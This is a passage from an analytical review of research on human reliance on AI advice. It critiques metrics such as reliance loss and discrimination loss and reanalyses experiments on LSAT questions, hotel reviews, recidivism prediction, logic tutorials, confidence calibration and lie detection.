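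Another of their examples concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see whether it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise answer for themselves:

Avery's accuracy = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake's accuracy = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

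Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, despite the large difference in accuracy. (It is only "near" perfect because they might occasionally pick the same wrong category as the AI.)

The example is a good reason not to use reliance as a substitute for accuracy, but it is not a reason to prefer strategy grading, which would also give both Avery and Blake full marks. They differ in how well they recognise images, which a measure of reliance should arguably ignore. Blake even gains more from the AI, five percentage points compared with Avery's two.

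The doctor and loan examples raise better objections, but these matter more for single decisions than for averages. Luck tends to even out over many cases, so RAIR and RSR can still show which of two groups used similar advice better. Neither metric shows how well either group could have done, because even the best strategy falls short of 100% when outcomes are uncertain.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

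In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) grade strategies by calculation. They treat the person's first judgment and the AI's advice as two recommendations and work out how well an ideal decision-maker could do by choosing between them.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. The AI has a 0.8 probability of being right on each of six questions and a 0.3 probability on each of the other four. Exactly one of them is right on each question, so the person's first answer has a 0.2 probability of being right on each of the six and 0.7 on each of the four. The person then follows the AI on four of the six and three of the four.

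| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements on which the person follows the AI (the switch fraction) | (4 + 3) ÷ 10 | 70% |
| Baseline | Score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better | (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 10 | 0.60 |
| Rational benchmark | Score from picking the likelier answer every time | (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.7) ÷ 10 | 0.76 |
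| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | Best possible score from following the AI exactly seven times | (6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ 10 | 0.72 |
| Person's score | Expected score from the person's actual choices | (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) ÷ 10 | 0.52 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI six times out of ten, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%, and this person over-relies. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.16, is the most that anyone could gain by judging the advice case by case. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of it:

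reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the person's reliance level − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 0.20 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Here they add up to 1.5. A total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline, and this person would have scored higher by always following the AI. Adding questions on which the person and the AI agree would raise all the scores equally, so neither loss would change.

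Even the ideal decision-maker would fall short of a perfect score under outcome grading, with an expected RAIR of 80% and RSR of 70%. Outcome grading also counts every mistake equally, whereas Guo and colleagues weight mistakes by the expected loss in accuracy. Following the AI when it has a 0.3 chance of being right loses 0.4 of a right answer on average, compared with only 0.04 when its chance is 0.48.

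The names of the two losses can mislead, as a comparison of different strategies on the same ten questions shows.

| Strategy | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likelier answer | 60% | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Person in the example | 70% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Follow the AI on six questions chosen at random | 60% | 0.52 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
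| Never follow the AI | 0% | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0 |

Someone who always follows the AI does nothing to tell good advice from bad, yet has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to follow all the advice. Someone who follows it on six random questions has no reliance loss, but would do better following it on all ten. A designer who tried to reduce only one of these losses could therefore make decisions worse.

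### The LSAT experiment

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that studies finding AI explanations helpful had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In those studies, explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI would have done better alone. The researchers therefore looked for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

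One task consisted of 20 LSAT questions from a preparation book, each with four possible answers. The AI, a language model trained on similar exam questions, got 65% of them right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. The main experiment had five groups of about 100 online workers each. One group answered alone. The other four saw the AI's answer and its confidence from the start, and three of those also saw written arguments. Of these three, one saw an argument for the AI's preferred answer, one saw arguments for its top two answers, and one saw a second argument only when the AI was unsure.

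No available program could explain these questions well, so one of the researchers wrote the arguments. The researcher shortened the book's explanations for right answers and invented arguments of similar tone and length for wrong ones.

All four groups with AI advice achieved complementary performance. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were about 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than people who worked alone. Adding arguments did not significantly improve accuracy further. An argument for the AI's preferred answer tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, which is unsurprising because the arguments were written to persuade in both cases. Even so, about 63% to 66% of participants who saw two arguments, either always or only when the AI was unsure, said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw none.

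Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations encouraged people to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were right. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues agree that people in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker. But this lowered their scores only slightly, because the best possible score at their reliance level was close to the full benchmark. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

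Over-reliance can reduce accuracy this little when the extra advice that people follow is about as good as their own answers. Having four possible answers also limits the loss, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that in ten disagreements the AI is right five times, the person three times and neither of them twice. An ideal decision-maker could follow the AI five, six or seven times without losing any accuracy.

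Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people recognise which questions the AI is likely to get wrong, instead of ones that try to adjust their general trust in it. The results support this recommendation, but the sizes of the two losses are uncertain because participants saw the AI's answer from the start. The reanalysis had no record of their own first judgments, so it used the distribution of human answers to each question instead.

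### Hotel reviews with a much better AI

Unlike the LSAT experiment, an earlier hotel-review experiment in Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) left people almost no room to improve on the AI. The classifier classified about 87% of reviews correctly, and Lai and Tan did not add extra mistakes to its predictions. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews with one kind of assistance, without first answering on their own.

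| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan used "trust" to mean the share of verdicts that people followed. It was 78.7% with highlighted words, and still 73.4% when the highlighting was random. The first group's trust and accuracy figures imply that people in it followed about 79% of right verdicts and 74% of wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

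Guo and colleagues found that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline of always following the AI. A rough calculation shows why. If people are right 51.1% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, the person would be right and the AI wrong in only about 6.6% of reviews. Even someone who identified all of these would reach only 93.6% accuracy, and people who are mostly guessing are unlikely to identify them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

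The two losses are also unstable when the difference between the benchmark and the baseline is small, because both are divided by that difference. The most accurate group scored 12.4 points below the AI. If the benchmark was six points above the AI, this group's total loss was about 3, but if it was one point above, the total was about 13. Reporting the losses in percentage points is more useful in such cases.

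The reanalysis also compares highlighted words with the statement of accuracy. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was lower with the statement, which is puzzling because people cannot use a single figure for all reviews to identify which verdicts are wrong. The two groups' accuracy differed by only 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,600 decisions in each group.

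People also responded to accuracy figures with little regard for what the figures meant. In a further test, Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, and these participants still followed it more than those who saw no figure. When the researchers added that this meant 5 right answers out of 10, people followed the AI less and became less accurate, because the AI was actually right 87% of the time.

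### Predicting who will be re-arrested

Neither of these experiments recorded a first judgment from the people who saw advice. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) recorded one from about half of their 531 participants, so they could compare the sequential and concurrent protocols directly.

Participants read short descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each one, they estimated the probability of a re-arrest within three years and then separately predicted whether it had happened. They judged 14 offenders with feedback and no advice, and then 25 with a statistical tool's estimate and no feedback. The tool's predictions were right about 66% of the time. (Berger and colleagues used the yes-or-no answers of the group that decided first as one of their ten datasets.)

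People who answered before seeing the tool's estimate ended up closer to it than people who saw it from the start, with an average distance of 13.3 percentage points compared with 16.1. The researchers had suspected that people who saw the estimate from the start would anchor on it. On the yes-or-no answers, both groups agreed with the tool 65.4% of the time, and their accuracy was nearly the same, at 57.6% for people who answered first and 57.4% for those who did not.

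How much people seemed to rely on the tool depended on which answers the researchers looked at. Those who decided first moved their probability estimates an average of 37% of the way toward the tool's. This average excludes cases where the first estimate was within five points of the tool's, which avoids the extreme values that weight of advice can otherwise produce. But they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, though they thought they had changed 34%, and their agreement with the tool rose by less than four points.

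Participants' yes-or-no answers also often conflicted with their own probability estimates. When they put the probability of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted a re-arrest 26% of the time. The effect on these answers was weak, possibly because participants saw only the tool's probability and had to convert it into a yes or no themselves.

Guo and colleagues report that giving an independent answer first lowered reliance loss and slightly raised discrimination loss. They write the opposite about reliance loss in one sentence of their appendix, but the main text is explicit. This suggests that answering first helped people follow the tool to a more suitable extent, but did not help them choose when to follow it. The benefit was modest, since final accuracy hardly differed between the groups and both did worse than the tool alone.

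Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities than at giving yes-or-no answers, but their comparison of scores is unfair. They score both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error. Under this rule, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.75 without knowing anything, while yes-or-no answers that are right 66% of the time score 0.66. Better evidence for their conclusion is that people with advice scored higher than people without it on probabilities, but barely higher on yes-or-no answers.

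### How much the ideal decision-maker should know

The probabilities were given in the example of ten disagreements, but in a real experiment researchers have to estimate them, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Every hotel review is different, and each has a single right answer. If the ideal decision-maker learns from the same reviews used to test it, it knows every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the resulting score as an upper bound on the true benchmark.

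Overfitting would raise the benchmark in the ten-question example from 0.76 to 1.00, because at least one of the person and the AI is right on every question. The person's score of 0.52 would then be 0.48 below the benchmark instead of 0.24. Half of this shortfall would come from uncertainty that nobody could have resolved, so the person would be blamed for bad luck, like the patient with the excellent doctor.

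Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound. They sort similar cases into groups and tell the ideal decision-maker only which group a case belongs to. Groups that are too broad hide differences that a person could have used, and groups that are too narrow bring back the overfitting. The researchers choose the number of groups by checking how well the strategy works on held-out data.

Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of either loss. Recruiting more people would not remove the problem for the LSAT questions. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so an ideal decision-maker who can learn about each question separately would still learn the correct answer to each one.

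The restriction to two recommendations can also make the benchmark too low. Suppose a person estimates the chance of re-arrest at 40%, the tool estimates it at 80%, and the true chance is 60%. Either estimate has an expected score of 0.72 under the squared-error rule, but an estimate of 60%, halfway between them, scores 0.76. The ideal decision-maker cannot choose 60% because it has to adopt one of the two estimates. Many real participants do compromise, so they could in principle beat a benchmark that is supposed to be the best possible score.

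Like RAIR and RSR, the method works best with a sequential protocol. Guo and colleagues also assume that people consider both their own judgment and the AI's advice. The method still assigns a reliance level to someone who skips the first question or ignores the advice, but that level means little.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good result. The experiments above reward correct predictions, but a judge has other aims. Fogliato and colleagues found that Pennsylvania judges imprisoned 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the re-arrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%). The seriousness of the offence mattered as well as the risk, so predicting re-arrest would be the wrong benchmark for those sentences.

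Even an accurate measure of discrimination loss does not identify its cause. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right about a case, or how likely they are to be right themselves. Guo and colleagues point out that these problems need different remedies, such as better information about the AI for the first and about the person's own performance for the second.

### What an explanation can add

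Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the same ideal decision-maker to study explanations. They first prove that an AI's explanation has no value for this decision-maker, because it is calculated from the case and the AI's prediction and so adds no information to them. For example, highlighting words in a review does not help a reader who already makes perfect use of every word. Explanations can help real people only because people use the available information imperfectly.

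The researchers then define three values for judging whether an explanation is worthwhile:

- **Theoretic value** is the ideal decision-maker's score with full information about each case, minus its score from giving the same answer every time. If this is small, no explanation can help much.
- **Human-complementary value** is the ideal score with full information, minus the best score obtainable from people's answers without the explanation. It measures how much useful information people have not yet used.
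- **Behavioural value** is how well people actually do with the explanation, minus how well they do without it.

The first two can be estimated before testing the explanation on people, though the second requires a pilot study of how people perform without it. If a decision-maker may know things missing from the data, such as a doctor who has examined the patient, the researchers suggest adding that person's own decisions to the ideal decision-maker's information.

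They applied this to the hotel reviews and to two other tasks from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. For those two tasks, most explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already used, and none reliably improved accuracy. For the hotel reviews, highlighted words raised accuracy by about 10 points, similar reviews by 8 and random highlighting by 7.

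The random highlighting shows why behavioural value needs careful interpretation. It contained no useful information about the reviews, so it probably worked by leading people to follow a mostly accurate AI more often, as the richer displays of used-car advice did. Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss would help distinguish this kind of gain from better judgment.

The estimates of theoretic value may also still be overfitted. For the hotel reviews, the paper's rounded figures imply that the ideal decision-maker would be right almost 100% of the time, well above the classifier's 87%. People may therefore not have had some of the information they supposedly failed to use.

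The 2025 paper also disputes the main claim of Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only when they make the advice easier to verify. Their best example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way out and draws the route, a person can check the route much faster than they could find one. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but not whether its verdict is right. Among the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed, all five whose explanations supported verification achieved complementary performance. Three others did too, but it was unclear whether their explanations had contributed. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

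Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer. Telling people that an AI is often wrong does not help them check any one piece of advice, but it may lead them to make better use of their own knowledge. This is a sound objection to the idea that explanations can help only through verification, but a weaker one to Fok and Weld's account of what happens in practice. The hotel-review explanations improved people's accuracy but left it below the AI's, and the beer and book explanations added no reliable benefit. In neither case did an explanation that people could not verify help them beat both the AI and their own unaided judgment.

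The maze example also fits both accounts. An ideal decision-maker would see the way out immediately and gain nothing from the drawn route, while a real person gains a great deal because checking a route takes less effort than finding one.

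## Logic questions and the effect of correcting people's view of their own skill

Someone who misjudges their own chance of being right needs different help from someone who misjudges the AI. In a study by He and colleagues, a short tutorial showed people their mistakes on logic questions to correct their view of their own skill. Afterwards, people estimated their scores more accurately, but they did not reliably make better use of the AI's advice, and some seemed to use it much worse. Much of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted participants into groups.

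### The experiment

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. The usual explanation is that they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 research, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. He et al. expected people who overestimate themselves in this way to reject good advice from an AI because they would think they knew better.

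Of the 314 people recruited online, 65 failed attention checks and were excluded, which left 249. Each person answered 16 questions in a sequential protocol. Each question had a short passage and four possible answers. In one, a physician cites the lower rate of ulcer prescriptions in his country as evidence that people there get fewer ulcers, and participants choose the fact that would most strengthen his argument. Participants earned a £0.10 bonus for each correct answer.

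Participants answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then another batch of six. The AI was right on four questions in each batch of six and on two of the middle four. After each batch of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. He and colleagues subtracted the actual score from this estimate, so a positive result means the participant overestimated their score.

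Half the participants received the middle four questions as a tutorial. They saw the right answer to each question and, if they had answered incorrectly, an explanation of why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same questions without feedback.

Half the people in each of these groups also saw explanations based on "logic units", which are short pieces of text linked by causal relations. The display highlighted the five units that a language model had attended to most. These highlights had no significant effect on any measure, and only 28% of the people who saw them rated them positively.

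### Overestimation and under-reliance

The table shows how people did on the first six questions, before any tutorial. The last row adds RAIR and RSR together.

| Measure | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreement fraction | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 65% | 53% | 28% |
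| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| RAIR + RSR | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores had the lowest average on every measure. He et al. conclude that overestimation leads to under-reliance. The low switch fraction and RAIR fit this conclusion, but the low RSR does not, because people who are merely too sure of themselves should be good at keeping right answers when the AI is wrong.

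Of the other two groups, people who underestimated their scores had a much higher RSR and were more accurate than people who estimated them correctly. Both groups followed the AI about equally often, so the agreement and switch fractions would not show that the underestimators used its advice better.

The RSR figures are particularly uncertain. Each batch contained only two pieces of wrong advice, and many participants probably had no correct initial answer on those questions, which would leave their RSR undefined. The paper does not explain how the researchers treated these missing values. However, one of its p-values fits a sample in which all 50 overestimators who took the tutorial had an RSR in both batches, which is very unlikely unless the researchers filled in missing values. The low averages suggest that they used zero. If so, participants who had no correct initial answer on those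 questions would get the same RSR as those who abandoned every correct answer for the AI's wrong advice.

A more serious problem affects the whole table. The same six answers determined both how well people used advice and whether they had overestimated their score. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of getting each question right, close to the actual average, and estimates that they got four out of six right. By luck alone, about half of them would overestimate their score, with an average accuracy of 41%, and about a fifth would underestimate it, with an average accuracy of 86%. This gap is wider than the real one, even though everyone in the example is equally skilled and equally self-aware.

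Under-reliance could also cause overestimation instead of resulting from it. The AI was right on two-thirds of the questions, so people who rejected much of its advice would usually score lower, and those who did not realise this would count as having overestimated themselves. He and colleagues also found that 73% of the least accurate quarter of participants overestimated their scores, compared with 11% of the most accurate quarter, but this comparison has the same weakness.

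Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, avoided this overlap when analysing 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. To predict how much a radiologist would gain from AI on one patient, Martin measured their unaided accuracy and confidence on other patients only. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.49 percentage points, almost as much as the average gain of 0.52 points.

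This is better evidence that self-knowledge and good use of AI go together. But the association was weaker and no longer significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration. The association also doesn't show whether improving someone's calibration would make them use AI better.

### Before and after the tutorial

To measure the tutorial's effect, He and colleagues looked at the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, 37 of whom had underestimated it and 50 of whom had overestimated it. The average error in their estimates fell significantly, from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The last column of the table combines the two groups, weighted by size.

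| Measure, before → after | Underestimators | Overestimators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% | 57% → 53% |
| Agreement fraction | 68% → 70% | 60% → 57% | 63% → 63% |
| Switch fraction | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% | 38% → 41% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 68% → 44% | 27% → 41% | 44% → 42% |
| RAIR | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% | 43% → 40% |
| RSR | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% | 47% → 43% |

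Overestimators improved on the last three measures, but none of the gains met the significance threshold of 0.0125, which was strict because the researchers were testing four hypotheses. Underestimators got significantly worse on the same three measures and on accuracy. The agreement and switch fractions barely changed in either group, so a researcher who reported only those two would have missed these changes.

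Similar changes could have occurred even if the tutorial had done nothing. People picked for an unusually high or low score tend to score closer to the average next time (regression to the mean). After the tutorial, the two groups were right 55% and 51% of the time, close to each other and to the overall average of 57%.

The improvement in self-assessment may have the same cause, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. In the imaginary group above, where everyone estimates four right answers and nobody learns anything, the average error among those who were wrong the first time would still fall from 1.45 questions to 1.03. That drop is most of the improvement He and colleagues observed.

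They also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. But they define self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score, so a higher score automatically reduces overestimation. If people's estimates and scores changed independently and by similar amounts, this calculation would still attribute about 50% of the gain to better self-assessment.

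A fairer test compares everyone who was randomly assigned to the tutorial with everyone who was not. On the last six questions, these groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The differences closest to the significance threshold were in RAIR (p = .031), the switch fraction (p = .050) and the agreement fraction (p = .054). The paper does not report the direction of these differences, but its other averages imply that people who took the tutorial accepted less advice and scored about four percentage points lower.

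He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, so the effects cancelled out. Testing this would require comparing each group with similar people who did not take the tutorial. Many of the 125 people who did not take it had misjudged their first score, but the paper does not report this comparison. Without it, the experiment cannot establish that correcting people's view of their own skill helps one group or harms the other. Designers still have a reason not to treat better self-assessment as a sign of better reliance, because people's estimates became more accurate while their combined RAIR and RSR fell slightly.

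### Whether people felt superior to the AI

He and colleagues offer an explanation for the underestimators' decline. The tutorial may have shown them that they were better at the task than they had thought and that the AI made mistakes. They may then have felt superior to the AI and rejected advice they needed. The researchers also mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake.

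Either explanation predicts that people would switch to the AI's answer less often, which would lower their RAIR and raise their RSR. RAIR did fall, from 68% to 45%, but RSR also fell, from 72% to 30%. Underestimators' switch fraction stayed about the same, but they switched less often when the AI was right and more often when it was wrong.

Average trust in the AI did not change after the tutorial either (3.00 before and 3.02 after, on a five-point scale). He et al. say that the change in self-assessment can hardly explain why underestimators relied on the AI less appropriately. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, because people picked for an unusually good first batch would probably do worse on both rates in the second.

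The randomised comparison does not fully rule out the researchers' account, since the tutorial may have made people in general a little less willing to accept advice. Researchers could test that account directly by asking people to estimate the AI's score as well as their own, before and after the tutorial.

### Overestimating oneself or the AI

The self-assessment question in this experiment covered the answers people gave after seeing the AI's advice, so someone could overestimate their score by overrating either their own ability or the AI's.

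In the first experiment of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 law-school test questions with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. They estimated that they would have got 11.6 right alone and that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right alone, when it actually averaged 13.7. They seem to have overestimated their scores mainly because of their faith in the AI. 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

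He and colleagues would class these people as overestimators, but they showed little reluctance to follow advice. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later experiment by the same research group, participants were again optimistic about their joint performance with the AI but underestimated the AI itself. A designer who knows only that someone overestimates their joint performance cannot tell whether that person needs to rely on the AI more or less.

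The Dunning-Kruger effect may not appear when people work with an AI. Some researchers think the effect is partly a statistical artefact, because the lowest scorers include many who were unlucky. Fernandes and colleagues therefore used a model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from poor knowledge of one's own skill. They found the effect among 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, but not among people who used ChatGPT.

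A second experiment, with 452 people, offered a bonus for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and those without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount.

### Later attempts to calibrate confidence

Other experiments measure people's confidence in each answer before the advice appears, which keeps it separate from their confidence in the AI. More confident people switch to the AI's answer less often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 36% when it was at the highest. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that overconfidence may both distort people's initial belief and make them give that belief too much weight when advice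 arrives.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar difference when 121 people predicted movements in share prices. People accepted the AI's advice in 23% of disagreements when they were confident and 42% when they were not. The researchers say that shaping people's confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%, but they did not test this directly. They estimated it by comparing decisions people made with high and low confidence, and assumed that changing someone's confidence would change their behaviour to match. They did vary how positive or negative the texts about each company sounded, and found that this was associated with people's confidence.

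The proposal also requires lowering people's self-confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong. A system that could tell these cases apart could correct its own advice instead.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) directly tested whether calibrating people's confidence changes how they use advice. In its final experiment, 117 people predicted others' incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half first completed a practice session with feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their confidence was then better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

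They also rejected correct advice less often, which was the aim of the earlier tutorial. But the agreement fraction, switch fraction, over-reliance and accuracy with initial disagreement did not change significantly. The fall in under-reliance may partly reflect practice, because people who had received feedback were also more accurate before they saw any advice, and this measure of under-reliance does not account for their first answers.

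Although feedback improved people's calibration, those who received it made more mistakes than those who did not when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Following the more confident party works well only when confidence is a good guide to who is right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's own confidence also drifts toward the confidence an AI displays, which improves calibration for some people and worsens it for others.

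Calibration can also improve without people getting better at telling easy cases from hard ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

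When participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.041 instead of 0.063. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. The group that saw the cautious probabilities seems to have learned mainly to give less extreme estimates across the board. The experiment did not test how people used advice, but someone who becomes equally less sure of every answer would probably accept more of both right and wrong advice.

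## Lie detection, unreliable chat assistants and the gap between belief and action

Practice and feedback can make people's estimates more accurate without making them noticeably better at choosing when to follow an AI. A designer therefore has to decide whether a system should correct what users believe about the AI or how they act on its advice. Correct beliefs can fail to produce good choices even for someone who always acts on them. Experiments that recorded both beliefs and choices also show that people often act against what they say they believe.

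### Right on average, wrong about the cases

Suppose volunteers identify animals in wildlife photographs with help from an AI. Half the photographs were taken during the day and half at night. The AI is right on 90% of the daytime photographs and 50% of the night ones, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Each volunteer alone is right on 60% of both kinds, and uses whichever answer they think is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's.

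| What the volunteer believes | AI by day | AI by night | Own accuracy | Follows the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's average | 70% | 70% | 60% | Always | 70% |
| An exaggerated difference | 99% | 10% | 60% | By day only | 75% |
| Both true rates | 90% | 50% | 60% | By day only | 75% |
| Both true rates, but overrates themselves | 90% | 50% | 95% | Never | 60% |

The volunteer who says 70% every time is calibrated, because the AI is right about 70% of all the photographs. The volunteer who says 99% for one kind of photograph and 10% for the other is wrong about both kinds, yet makes better choices. Calibration on average is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the best choices. A volunteer's choice depends only on whether they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

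Average squared error, a standard score for probability estimates, would rank these two volunteers the wrong way round. It is 0.21 for the volunteer who always says 70% and 0.25 for the one who says 99% and 10%, and lower is better. Telling volunteers, correctly, that the AI is right 70% of the time could even do harm. If the volunteer who exaggerates the difference believed this and applied it to every photograph, they would start following the AI at night and lose five percentage points.

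More detailed beliefs help, since someone who knows both rates can avoid the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases (discrimination loss). But as the last row shows, even perfect knowledge of the AI does not help someone who greatly overrates themselves.

### Lie detection with good and bad advisors

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when people learn how accurate an AI is. Their 545 online participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a well-known mountaineer. The real one had to answer truthfully, while the other two could lie. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

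Each participant judged five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and chose whether to keep their own answer or switch. The guesses came from a system based on GPT-4, which correctly judged 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts to create three advisors, which were right on one, two and three of the five respectively. Half the participants learned their advisor's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

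| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | First accuracy | Switched | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

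The "switched" column is a share of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed, so it is lower than the switch fraction would be. The transcripts also differed between the three advisors, so the fairest comparisons are between people with the same advisor.

Participants who did not know their advisor's accuracy expected it to be right between 54% and 58% of the time on average, whichever advisor they had. That was far too high for the two weaker advisors and about right for the best. Telling participants the advisor's accuracy significantly reduced switching to the weaker advisors and made no clear difference with the best one. It also prevented the significant drop in participants' accuracy that the worst advisor had caused. The researchers randomly chose who learned the advisor's accuracy, so this is good evidence for correcting beliefs.

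Among participants who did not know how accurate the AI was, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that each additional correct guess a person expected from the AI, out of five, was associated with switching on 4.4 percentage points more of the transcripts. That amounts to a difference of about 22 points between someone who expected five correct guesses and someone who expected none. The researchers conclude that inflated expectations entirely explain the undue reliance on weak advisors, but this comparison cannot establish that, because participants stated their expectations after deciding. Some may have given the AI a high estimate because they had just followed it.

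The experiment also shows that knowing how accurate an AI is isn't enough for people to rely on it well. People with the best advisor knew or correctly guessed its accuracy, but they also gave their own guesses about a 60% chance of being right, when the true figure was about 37%. They scored 12 to 14 points lower than they would have by accepting all of the AI's guesses. People who knew that their advisor was right only one time in five still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have been right more often.

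### Asking about beliefs can change behaviour

In the main experiment, people stated their expectations in a closing questionnaire and received a flat payment for completing it. Bhattacharya and colleagues also recruited 181 people for a second version, in which participants stated their expectations before they saw any of the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if they were right.

On average, people expected about 3.2 right answers out of five in the second version and 2.8 in the main experiment. The researchers treat the two as equivalent because a test of the whole distributions found no significant difference, but an ordinary comparison of the averages suggests the gap is real. People may have become less optimistic once they saw some of the guesses.

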